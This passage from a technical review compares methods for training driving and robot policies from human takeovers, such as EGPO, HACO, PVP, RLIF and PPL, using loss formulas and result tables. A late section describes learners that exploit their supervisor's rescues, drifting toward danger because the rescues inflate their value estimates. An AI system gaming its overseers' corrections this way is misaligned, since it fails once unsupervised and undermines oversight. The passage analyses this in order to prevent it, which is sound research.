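Intervention weighted regression (IWR) is also imitation, but it gives takeovers more weight than other training data. A weighted loss generally has the form $-\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, here with a larger $w_i$ for takeover steps. If a batch contains 95 ordinary steps and 5 takeover steps, the takeovers make up 5% of the total weight when all steps are weighted equally. Raising each takeover step's weight from 1 to 19 increases their share to half. The extra weight is useful because takeovers become rare as the learner improves, and they come from the most difficult moments. Peng and colleagues object that IWR does nothing to suppress the rejected action and treats each step in isolation.

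Both methods assume that the supervisor's actions are good. The timing of a takeover matters less. An unnecessary takeover by a good driver only adds another demonstration, although a late takeover demonstrates a late correction.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning, and a correction to it

An off-policy algorithm can use all three rows of the table. It trains the critic on the executed actions with the loss

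$$L_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $a'$ is an action that the learner's current policy would take in the next state. The supervisor's actions don't have to be optimal, because the reward shows how good they were.

The weakness is again that the critic has no target for the rejected action. Driving on has always led to high returns on open roads, so the network might estimate its value at 33, above the 30.7 for braking. In normal reinforcement learning, the learner would then drive on, crash, and lower its estimate. Here the human takes over every time, so the learner never crashes and the error can persist.

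Peng and colleagues therefore added a term to EGPO's loss from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from fixed recordings without further experiment. If $B_{\text{sup}}$ is the set of states in which the teacher was in control, the new critic loss is

$$L_Q + \beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_{\text{sup}},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{learner}}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_{\text{sup}},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{sup}}}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr).$$

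Minimising the part in brackets lowers the values of actions the learner would take and raises the values of the teacher's actions. If the braking record were the only data, the estimate for braking would settle at 30.7 + β, and the estimate for driving on would keep falling until the learner stopped proposing it. Once the learner's actions match the teacher's, the two expectations cancel and the part in brackets no longer changes the values.

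Removing this term reduced EGPO's test success rate from 85% to 80%, but it also reduced the average number of collisions per test drive from 0.56 to 0.43. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the success rates had standard deviations of 5 and 8 percentage points, so neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs. Peng and colleagues say the term makes training more stable. Using the term also assumes that the teacher's action is better than the learner's at every takeover, which is wrong for the teacher that refuses to overtake a slow car.

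In another variant, the reward was always zero, so the takeovers were the learner's only training signal. It still completed 79% of its test drives.

### Values without a reward

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* drops the reward entirely. HACO's critic estimates a *proxy value*, which is high for actions like the human's and low for actions the human rejected. Let $a_n$ be the learner's proposal, $a_h$ the human's action and $\hat a$ the executed one, and let $I$ be 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The loss is

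$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\gamma \tilde V(s') - Q(s,\hat a)\bigr)^2 + I\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\tilde V(s')$ is the proxy value the learner can expect from the next state, plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The bonus encourages the learner to explore whatever the human permits. The first part of the loss is the usual critic update without the reward, and it spreads the proxy values to steps where the human did not take over. The second part is EGPO's conservative term, applied to the recorded proposals. HACO also penalizes the learner for causing takeovers, as a later section explains.

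Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, uses fixed labels of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a_h)-1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s,a_n)+1\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,\hat a)-\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Because the labels apply to values rather than rewards, the first part needs no next state. This is how PVP avoids the problem with the −1 reward. Multiplying out the two squares gives

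$$Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2 + 2\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr),$$

so PVP contains HACO's term, doubled, and two squares that stop the values from growing without limit. When Peng and colleagues used the unbounded version instead, the values of extreme human actions kept rising and the policy quickly learned to act in extremes. Its success rate in CARLA, a driving simulator, was 27%, compared with 73% for PVP.

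In the lorry example, the labels at 8 metres are +1 for braking and −1 for driving on. The second part of the loss then sets the target for driving on at 9 metres to 0.99 times the value of the best action at 8 metres, or 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. So the action that led straight to an emergency gets almost the highest possible value, because the human has shown how to escape the emergency.

In the driving tests, PVP builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm whose target uses the value of the policy's own next action instead of the maximum over actions. The target at 9 metres is then about −0.99 as long as the learner would still drive on at 8 metres. This negative target may make the learner slow down sooner, but it changes to +0.99 once the learner can copy the emergency stop at 8 metres.

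PVP assumes that the human acts well and takes over at the right times. It assigns a value of −1 to every action the learner proposes during a takeover, however close that action is to the human's. If the learner proposes an action of −0.9 while the human applies −1.0, a smooth network cannot give such similar actions opposite values, and both estimates end up near zero. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning and that their method needs an attentive human throughout training.

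### How well PVP works

Five college students with driving licences supervised the training. In MetaDrive with a keyboard, the results were as follows.

| Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% |
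| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 85.7% |

PVP needed far less human driving than the other supervised methods here, though in CARLA it used more than IWR and HACO. Its success rate in CARLA was 73%, compared with 60% for IWR, 47% for HG-DAgger and 40% for HACO. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a PVP learner could drive after 16 minutes of training, with only 1,200 steps under human control.

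The rankings warrant some caution. Peng and colleagues repeated the PVP runs but not those of the competing human-supervised methods, and they reported the best version of the policy from each run. HACO's poor result is also surprising, because it beat both reinforcement learning and imitation learning by a wide margin in its inventors' experiments.

Variants of PVP help explain why it works. Without the part of the loss that spreads values between steps, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%. PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the learner's own driving. Before PVP sampled this way, learners sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, because the human's demonstrations of it were short. Drawing from the two kinds of data in proportion to their size reduced the success rate in CARLA from 73% to 33%.

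A learner with randomness in its actions did even worse, with 20% success. The supervisors reported that the car swerved about and that they could not react when it suddenly headed for the roadside. The learning method therefore affects the supervisor's job, and a policy that is harder to supervise also yields worse takeover data.

Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered success to 76% in MetaDrive and 47% in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what the humans want. The two parts of the loss may also conflict, because a reward counted in metres gives returns in the tens or hundreds, while the labels push the value of the same action toward 1. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about whether a reward could help if it were combined with takeovers differently.

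### A penalty just before the takeover

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, penalises the step before the takeover. The car did carry out that action, so its next state is known:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor takes over at step } t+1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An off-policy algorithm then learns from all the steps, including the supervisor's.

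In the lorry example, driving on at 9 metres gets the −1 reward. Driving on at 10 metres gets 0, but it leads to the state at 9 metres. If the learner would drive on there too, and no more takeovers follow, the target at 10 metres is 0 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99. One step earlier it is −0.98, and it keeps moving closer to 0 at each step before that. If the learner brakes gently at 20 metres and the human doesn't take over, that action is worth 0, so the policy shifts toward it. RLIF therefore learns to avoid needing an emergency stop, whereas HG-DAgger would learn to make the emergency stop from the same takeover.

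Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. RLIF therefore doesn't assume that the human's actions are good, but it relies heavily on the human taking over at the right time. For example, if the human lets a car stay parked because it can't crash, the car earns 0, the highest return available. The human has to take over when the car makes no progress as well as when it is in danger.

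RLIF can also penalise the wrong action if a teacher checks proposals before the car carries them out. In the introduction's example, the teacher took over at step 2 because the learner proposed steering toward the lorry. RLIF would penalise the steering at step 1, which was almost identical to the teacher's own proposal.

Luo and colleagues also analyse how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. They distinguish the policy that the supervisor acts by, with expected return $V^{\text{exp}}$, from a reference policy that the supervisor uses to judge the learner, with return $V^{\text{ref}}$. If $V^*$ is the best possible return, then under their assumptions

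$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\bigl(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\bigr) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss of value the supervisor tolerates before taking over, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from those of the two other policies. Suppose the best return is 100, and the supervisor judges by a policy that returns 95 but acts by one that returns 60. The first term is then 5, compared with 40 in the corresponding bound for DAgger, because DAgger learns only from the supervisor's actions. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the smaller bound doesn't prove that RLIF will do better on a particular task.

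### Testing RLIF

The simulated tasks were rotating a pen with a robotic hand and making two kinds of legged robot move forward. The supervisors were programs of varying skill. In the main version, the supervisor usually took over when a separate critic rated the supervisor's action sufficiently higher than the learner's. In another version, it took over at random. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest supervisors. Pen scores are success rates in percent, and for the other two tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert.

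| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, critic's timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

When the critic timed the takeovers, RLIF learned to walk and hop well from supervisors who could barely do either. On Walker, it could not do this when the takeovers came at random, so the timing must have provided most of the information.

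That information came from a strong critic. When Luo and colleagues trained the critic on data from a 10% expert instead of a 110% expert, RLIF's score on Walker with the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 34. The imitation methods used a rule that compared actions, so they had no access to the stronger critic's judgement. Every learner also started with recordings of expert behaviour (50 attempts for Pen and Hopper, 10 for Walker), so the weak supervisors were not the only source of knowledge about the task. The experiments support the narrower claim that a supervisor who judges well can train a learner even if they perform the task poorly.

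Real people seem able to time their takeovers usefully, at least on short tasks. Luo and colleagues had an operator supervise a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes in total, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

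### Corrections for states the car never reached

In the braking example, if the human hadn't intervened, the car would have been 7 metres from the lorry a tenth of a second later, then 6, then 5, still at full speed. The human would presumably have wanted it to brake in all those states. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) turns this inferred preference into training data.

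Their method, PPL, predicts where the car will be over the next second if the learner keeps repeating its current action. It shows the prediction to the human as a row of dots, so the human can take over before the danger is close. With each takeover step, the program also stores a preference for the current state and each of the next $L$ predicted states: the human's action $a^+$ is better than the learner's action $a^-$. The policy's loss is

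$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)\sim D_h}\bigl[\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The second term is HG-DAgger's. The first falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and it comes from research on training language models to translate. No critic is involved, so the rejected action doesn't need an outcome.

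PPL assumes that the supervisor's actions are good and that one correction remains right for several steps. The second assumption is reasonable for braking, but a gentle left turn that clears the lorry from 8 metres away may hit it from 4. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that expresses the trade-off in choosing $L$. A larger $L$ covers more of the states the learner would visit by itself, but makes the preferences less accurate. In MetaDrive, $L = 4$ worked best, which is less than half a second of driving.

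Five university students supervised training with PPL and competing methods in MetaDrive, for 10,000 steps each. Policies trained with PPL completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for PVP, 45% for ThriftyDAgger and 23% for IWR. PPL used 2,900 steps of human control, against 4,900 for PVP. PVP had scored 86% in the earlier experiment, where training was four times as long.

Cai and colleagues also used trained programs as supervisors, which separates the effect of the display from that of the loss. With the same rule for taking over, success was 81% with both terms of the loss, 42% with imitation alone and 4% with preferences alone. Copying the supervisor's action in the predicted states, without contrasting it with the rejected one, gave only 36%, so the gain comes at least partly from the contrast and not only from having more states to train on. The method has so far run only in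 simulation, though success was still 78% when a simple physical model of the car, rather than the simulator, predicted its path.

### Preferences alongside a reward

None of the reward-free methods can tell when the human's correction was a poor one. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, bring the reward back as a check. A robot arm receives a reward of 1 for completing its task and 0 otherwise, and an off-policy algorithm learns from the executed actions as usual. The rejected actions affect only the policy, through an additional loss:

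$$L_{\text{pref}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[g(s)\,\bigl(\lVert \tilde a - a_h\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_n\rVert\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The policy's current action $\tilde a$ moves toward the human's action and away from the rejected one. The *gate* $g(s)$, a small network with an output between 0 and 1, determines how strongly. Its training target in takeover states is

$$\sigma\bigl(Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,\tilde a)\bigr),$$

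and in all other states training pushes it toward 0. If the critic values the human's action at 0.6 and the policy's at 0.2, the target is 0.60. If the policy has become the better of the two by the same margin, the target is 0.40. With a single reward of 1, the values should differ by at most about 1, so the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. The gate can weaken a bad correction but not switch it off.

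The loss specifies the direction of the correction and leaves its size to the reward. In the steering example from the introduction, the supervisor chose −0.40 and the learner had proposed +0.10. The loss uses the distance to the supervisor's action minus the distance to the learner's. Steering at −0.40 gives 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, and steering at −0.80 gives 0.40 − 0.90, which is also −0.50. OHP-RL assumes that the human's action is better than the rejected one, but not that it is the best available.

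Mo and colleagues tested this by changing what the human did. The task was to pick up and place a small sandbag. In the main experiment, the human moved the arm back toward a good path. OHP-RL succeeded in 68% of attempts, and SILRI, which adds imitation of the human to reinforcement learning, succeeded in 66%. When the human only moved the arm away from danger, OHP-RL fell to 52% and SILRI to 30%.

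On two other tasks, pressing a bell and pushing a ball, OHP-RL succeeded in 100% and 70% of attempts. HIL-SERL, which trains an off-policy critic on takeovers without treating the rejected action specially, succeeded in 98% and 36%, and in 16% with the sandbag. Ordinary off-policy learning seems to be enough for the bell task, which is easy, but not for the two harder ones. A modified PVP succeeded in 100% of attempts with the bell, 32% with the ball and 34% with the sandbag. HACO, which doesn't use the reward, never exceeded 6%.

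In the bell task, success fell from 100% to 34% without the reinforcement-learning loss for the policy, and to 76% with a gate fixed at 0.5, close to the average that the network had learned. The trained gate was highest near the bell's edge, so the human's corrections had the most influence where an approach from the side could knock the bell over.

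## Safety and learning speed in driving simulators

Most tests of whether takeovers make training safer and faster use simulators, where researchers can let a learner with no supervisor crash thousands of times for comparison.

### The MetaDrive test

MetaDrive builds roads out of standard pieces, such as straight sections, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, and places traffic, cones and warning triangles on them. It can generate any number of scenes, so researchers can train a learner on some roads and test it on others. Peng and colleagues trained EGPO in 100 scenes and tested it in 50 different ones. They preferred MetaDrive to CARLA, whose maps are fixed, because they wanted to know how well a learner drives on unfamiliar roads.

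At each step, the learner receives 240 distances to nearby objects, like those from a laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. It also receives the car's speed, heading and steering angle, the car's distance from the edges of the road, and the direction of the route. It outputs one number for steering and one for accelerating or braking.

Each collision with a vehicle or obstacle adds one unit of *cost*. Leaving the road seems to count too, because a version of EGPO that always drove off the road had a cost of exactly 1 per drive. The training cost includes every collision, whether the learner or the supervisor was in control. In the tests, the learner drives alone, and the main results are its success rate (the share of drives that reach the destination) and its average cost per drive.

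### EGPO and its teacher

EGPO's teacher had learned to drive with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO that adds a collision penalty, which grows while the cost exceeds a set limit. Peng and colleagues compared EGPO with PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, and SAC with a fixed collision penalty. They also gave several methods 250,000 recorded steps of the teacher's driving. They ran each experiment five times, with about 200,000 training steps per run.

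| Method | Test success | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 43% | 1.03 |
| CQL, from recordings | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO's learner succeeded about as often as its teacher and collided less than half as much, although the two collision figures had standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.57. It also did much better than the algorithms without a supervisor. EGPO's reward contains no collision penalty, so the learner must have learned the teacher's caution from the takeovers and the teacher's actions.

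Two of the methods that learned from recordings had fewer collisions than EGPO. Behaviour cloning had fewer partly because its car drove more slowly, averaging 15 km/h compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO's car. CQL is a more serious competitor, because it reached 72% success with a cost of 0.24 and its learner never had to drive during training. EGPO's success rate was 13 percentage points higher, but for anyone who already has a good teacher program, that gain may not justify letting a learner drive in traffic, even under supervision.

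EGPO's figures are even better in training than in testing. The safety cost per drive stayed close to zero, and the success rate was at the teacher's level from the start. The early figures mainly reflect the teacher's own driving, because it took over most often then. The learner's success rate without the teacher started low and rose quickly.

### The cost of training the teacher

EGPO's 200,000 steps do not include the teacher's training. Peng and colleagues do not report the total steps for that training, only that it took a long time and used batches of 160,000 steps. PPO, which trained the teacher, collects a new batch for each policy update, so a single update of the teacher took about 80% as many steps as all of EGPO's training.

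The comparison also omits the teacher's collisions. In the HACO experiments described below, PPO-Lagrangian had 11,640 collisions in a million steps. If EGPO's teacher crashed at a similar rate, it had about 1,900 collisions in its first batch alone. Peng and colleagues also adjusted the teacher's reward by hand, doubling the collision cost and adding penalties for dangerous actions.

In some of their PPL experiments, Cai and colleagues used trained supervisors that had each needed 20 million steps of training, or about 23 days of non-stop driving at ten steps a second. The learners under their supervision trained for 10,000 steps, which is less than 20 minutes at the same rate.

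These drawbacks matter less if the teacher already exists or will train many learners. If a teacher has to be trained for a single learner, the takeovers save nothing overall, because the accidents already happened during the teacher's training. EGPO's results are evidence that takeovers can pass on a skill safely, but the teacher first learned that skill through ordinary trial and error.

### People as supervisors

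A human supervisor already knows how to drive, so this hidden cost largely disappears. Peng and colleagues tested EGPO on a single map with a human in place of the teacher. After 15,000 steps, the learner succeeded in 90% of its test drives and had incurred about 6 units of cost during training. SAC-Lagrangian took 185,000 steps and 453 units of cost to reach 94%. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on 15,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination, although it used far more human driving than EGPO did.

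Peng and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. The 90% success rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is exactly the standard deviation of individual results when nine drives in ten succeed. It therefore probably measures the variation between test drives of one policy, not the variation between training runs.

The experiments in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* were larger, with 50 training scenes and 50 test scenes. The human sat at a steering wheel with pedals and pressed a paddle to take over. HACO trained for 30,000 steps, which took about 50 minutes, and the human was in control for 8,316 of them. The collision rates in the table are calculated from the totals.

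| Method | Training steps | Training cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Test success | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% | 2.38 |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% | 1.18 |

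HACO learned to drive about as well as the best method trained without a supervisor, using 33 times fewer steps and no reward. Policies trained on a recorded hour of human driving, about 36,000 steps, did much worse, succeeding in 1% of test drives with behaviour cloning and 11% with CQL.

HG-DAgger and IWR are harder to compare. Both began with 30,000 recorded steps of human driving, because 10,000 or 20,000 were too few to teach basic skills. Four supervised rounds of 5,000 steps each followed. If all their collisions happened in the supervised rounds, the rates per 1,000 steps would be 1.9 for HG-DAgger and 3.9 for IWR. A low collision count in training is worth little by itself, since HG-DAgger's learner could hardly drive at the end.

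HACO's learner drove cautiously. Its inventors explain that humans usually slow the car down to rescue it, so the learner also tends to drive slowly and give way often at junctions. This caution complicates the safety figures, because a slower car covers less ground in 1,000 steps and has fewer chances to hit something. Collisions per kilometre would be a fairer measure.

### A second simulator

CARLA has a small number of fixed towns. In the HACO experiment, the learner received an overhead image of the road with different kinds of object marked, so it had to learn to interpret images as well as to drive. It trained in one town and was tested in another.

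| Method | Training steps | Test success | Violations in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 8,000 | 35% | 11.8 |
| PPO | 500,000 | 35% | 80.8 |

In CARLA, HACO took about 10 minutes to match the success rate that PPO reached with over 60 times as many steps, and it had far fewer violations. Still, both policies failed on about two drives in three. PPO is also a fairly weak baseline. With a fixed collision penalty in MetaDrive, its success rate was 69%, compared with 82% for SAC, and there is no SAC result for CARLA.

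Peng and colleagues' PVP experiments, which used one CARLA town, showed a similar pattern. Without a supervisor, neither PPO nor TD3 completed a test route after a million training steps. On average, PPO got through 24% of the route and TD3 got through 11%. All the supervised methods had some success after only 24,000 steps.

### A hundred times safer?

HACO's inventors describe its training safety as two orders of magnitude better than that of the reinforcement-learning baselines. The totals roughly support this for SAC with a fixed penalty: 2,760 divided by 30 is about 92. But SAC also trained for much longer. Its average was 0.0028 units of cost per step, compared with 0.0010 for HACO, so

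$$\frac{2760}{30} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000}}_{\text{longer training: } 33} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.0028}{0.0010}}_{\text{higher rate: } 2.8}.$$

Most of the difference comes from the length of training. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, HACO's rate is only 1.8 times lower.

The total number of accidents is still the right number for somebody who wants a finished policy, because an unsupervised learner that stops after 30,000 steps is of no use. However, the experimenters chose to train for a million steps, and SAC might have reached 82% earlier. It had reached only 68% after 200,000 steps in the EGPO experiments, which suggests that it needs a long time, although the scenes and rewards were different.

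The rate is a better measure of how well a human prevents accidents, and a factor of 2.8 is modest. It may be an underestimate, because SAC's average includes hundreds of thousands of late steps, when it could already drive, while HACO's average comes entirely from the early period. On the other hand, an untrained car may barely move and so have few chances to collide with anything. A fair comparison would use SAC's first 30,000 steps, but the published totals cover only complete runs.

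The cost also treats all collisions alike. Knocking over a cone counts as much as hitting a car at full speed, so a supervisor who prevents the worst crashes but allows minor ones would get little credit. In a real car, where a crash could hurt someone, a human might take over earlier than in a simulator, which would lower the collision rate but leave the learner less time to drive.

### Other people, other results

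One human supervised each HACO experiment, so the spread of 4 percentage points in HACO's success rate across three runs doesn't measure how results would vary between supervisors. IWR and HG-DAgger were each run only once. In a test of a different style of supervision, the human took over less often but for longer, and HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 40%.

Later experiments suggest that such differences matter a great deal. HACO did badly in the PVP experiments, and its success rate in the PPL experiments of Cai and colleagues was 11% after 10,000 steps. The next table compares training costs in the PVP experiments with those in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which tested PVP again and introduced a method called C-HAC.

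| Experiments | Method | Training steps | Training cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | TD3, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| PVP | HACO | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| PVP | PVP | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| C-HAC | SAC, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 8,860 | 8.9 | 74% |
| C-HAC | PVP | 50,000 | 36 | 0.7 | 81% |
| C-HAC | C-HAC | 1,000,000 | 176 | 0.2 | 91% |

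In the PVP experiments, the supervised learners had at least as many collisions per step as TD3 did by itself. In the original HACO experiments, HACO's rate was higher than SAC's. Any safety these learners gained came from needing 25 times fewer steps. The supervisors also had collisions. Peng and colleagues recorded 39 in 30,000 steps of purely human driving, or 1.3 per 1,000.

The results were more favourable in the C-HAC experiments. PVP's collision rate was about one-twelfth of SAC's, and its success rate was close to the original one. The supervisors used a steering wheel, as in the original HACO experiments. The rates with a wheel were 0.7 and 1.0 per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.9 and 3.3 with a keyboard in the PVP experiments. The controls may explain some of the disagreement, but the people and scenes also differed.

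### A comparison over a million steps

Of the methods in these tables that began with a human supervisor, only C-HAC kept a supervisor for as many steps as the unsupervised learner trained. A human supervised the first 50,000 steps, driving for about 15,000 of them, and an extended form of PVP learned from the takeovers. C-HAC then copied the resulting policy and kept the original as a fixed teacher while the copy learned from the simulator's reward for another 950,000 steps.

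In this second stage, a critic estimates the expected return of each proposed action and how uncertain that return is. The learner is in control only if the probability that its action is better than the teacher's is above 85%. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 42 for the learner's action and 40 for the teacher's, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference of 2 then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$, so the probability that the learner's action is better is about 83%. This is below 85%, so the teacher takes over, even though its action has the lower estimated return.

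Over the full million training steps, C-HAC had 176 collisions and SAC had 8,860, about 50 times as many. Only about 36 of C-HAC's collisions happened in the human-supervised stage. The later stage, which needed no human supervision, had about 0.15 collisions per 1,000 steps.

Some of this advantage comes from C-HAC's learner already being able to drive when the long second stage began, while SAC started from nothing. But the teacher also helped. When the learner switched to the simulator's reward, its performance fell by 20% before recovering, compared with a 70% fall in a version without the teacher, which also had a much higher training cost. The final learner succeeded in 91% of test drives with a cost of 0.16, compared with 83% and 0.31 for the policy it had copied.

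The C-HAC experiments had only three runs, and at least one published figure looks wrong. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* lists 23 collisions in 100 recorded human drives but also an average of 0.39 per drive, which would mean 39 collisions.

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called H-DSAC in MetaDrive before training a real vehicle with it. H-DSAC's training cost of 32.12, return of 353.39 and success rate of 83% are identical to the figures for C-HAC's extended form of PVP, down to the standard deviations. The two methods are also nearly the same, so the figures probably come from the same runs, in which case H-DSAC's MetaDrive results are not independent confirmation.

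## Learners that rely on the supervisor

A supervisor's rescues raise the learner's score during training, so the learner can learn a policy that scores well only while somebody is there to rescue it.

### How a rescue makes a mistake look good

Suppose a learner on a road can either stay in its lane or drift to the edge. If it stays in its lane, it drives slowly and clumsily but never alarmingly enough for the teacher to take over, and it gains 0.8 metres now and 34 metres over the rest of the drive. If it drifts to the edge, it gains 1.0 metre now. At the next step it would drive off the road and end the drive, so the teacher takes over and steers back, gaining 0.9 metres. If the teacher does the same whenever necessary, the rest of the drive gains another 40 metres.

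| Action at step 1 | Who acts at step 2 | Value of the next state | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | learner | 34 | 0.8 + 0.99 × 34 = 34.5 |
| Drift to the edge | teacher | 0.9 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.5 | 1.0 + 0.99 × 40.5 = 41.1 |
| Drift to the edge | learner | 0 | 1.0 |

When the critic's estimates are based on the teacher acting at step 2, drifting has an estimated value of 41.1, so the policy shifts toward it. In a test, without the teacher, drifting is worth 1.0. The critic's estimate is higher because it includes the reward from the teacher's good driving after the mistake. Peng and colleagues describe such a learner as deceiving its guardian, though it has no intention to deceive.

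TS2C's critic makes this assumption. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, its target is

$$r - \lambda T(s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{mix}}(\cdot \mid s')}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the mixed policy, so the critic estimates each state's value as if the teacher will keep helping. These estimates are accurate during training but wrong for a car that will later drive alone. The error is small in most states because the teacher controls fewer than 5% of steps, but those steps include the ones where the learner would otherwise crash.

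EGPO and HACO draw the next action from the learner's own policy, so their estimates for drifting should be closer to 1.0. But both methods failed when tested without the penalty for takeovers.

### Training without a penalty

The table shows how the learners performed alone after training with different penalties. The two methods were tested with different rewards, so the returns are comparable only within each method.

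| Version | Test return | Cost per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 388 | 0.56 | 85% |
| EGPO, no takeover penalty | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |
| EGPO, simpler penalty update | 339 | 0.59 | 67% |
| HACO | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HACO, no takeover penalty | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |
| HACO, constant penalty | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |

Without a penalty, the EGPO and HACO learners both drove straight toward the boundary of the road. Peng and colleagues report that takeovers became extremely frequent during EGPO's training. The EGPO result covers five runs, but the HACO result comes from only one because human time was limited.

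According to *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, HACO's learner abuses takeovers because its critic estimates the value of the mixed policy. That explanation doesn't quite match the published formula, which uses the learner's next action. A more likely cause is that HACO has no reward, so high values come mainly from the term that raises the value of the human's actions during takeovers. Some of that value then passes to the actions that lead to a takeover, as happened with PVP and the lorry.

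EGPO's failure is harder to explain. As in the lorry example, the critic has no data on the rejected action. EGPO's conservative term is meant to correct for this, but apparently was not strong enough. CQL learned only from the teacher's driving and still succeeded in 72% of test drives, so a buffer full of that driving can't be the whole explanation for EGPO's failure.

### A price that adjusts itself

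EGPO sets a limit of $C = 20$ takeover steps per drive, or about four seconds of driving. Let $c_t$ be 1 when the teacher is in control and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda\Bigl(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t - C\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The number $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the penalty for each takeover step. When the learner exceeds the limit, the penalty rises until it outweighs the return that takeovers add. When the learner is within the limit, the penalty falls toward zero. A second critic estimates how many takeover steps an action will lead to, so that policy updates can balance them against the return.

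The usual way to update $\lambda$ is to add a small multiple of the excess after every round of training. The price then keeps rising for as long as the learner is over the limit, even if takeovers are already falling fast, and it takes a long time to come down again. Peng and colleagues found this very unstable. They replaced it with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. If $\delta$ is the number of takeover steps above the limit,

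$$\lambda = 5\,\delta + 0.01 \times (\text{sum of all } \delta \text{ so far}) + 0.1 \times (\text{change in } \delta).$$

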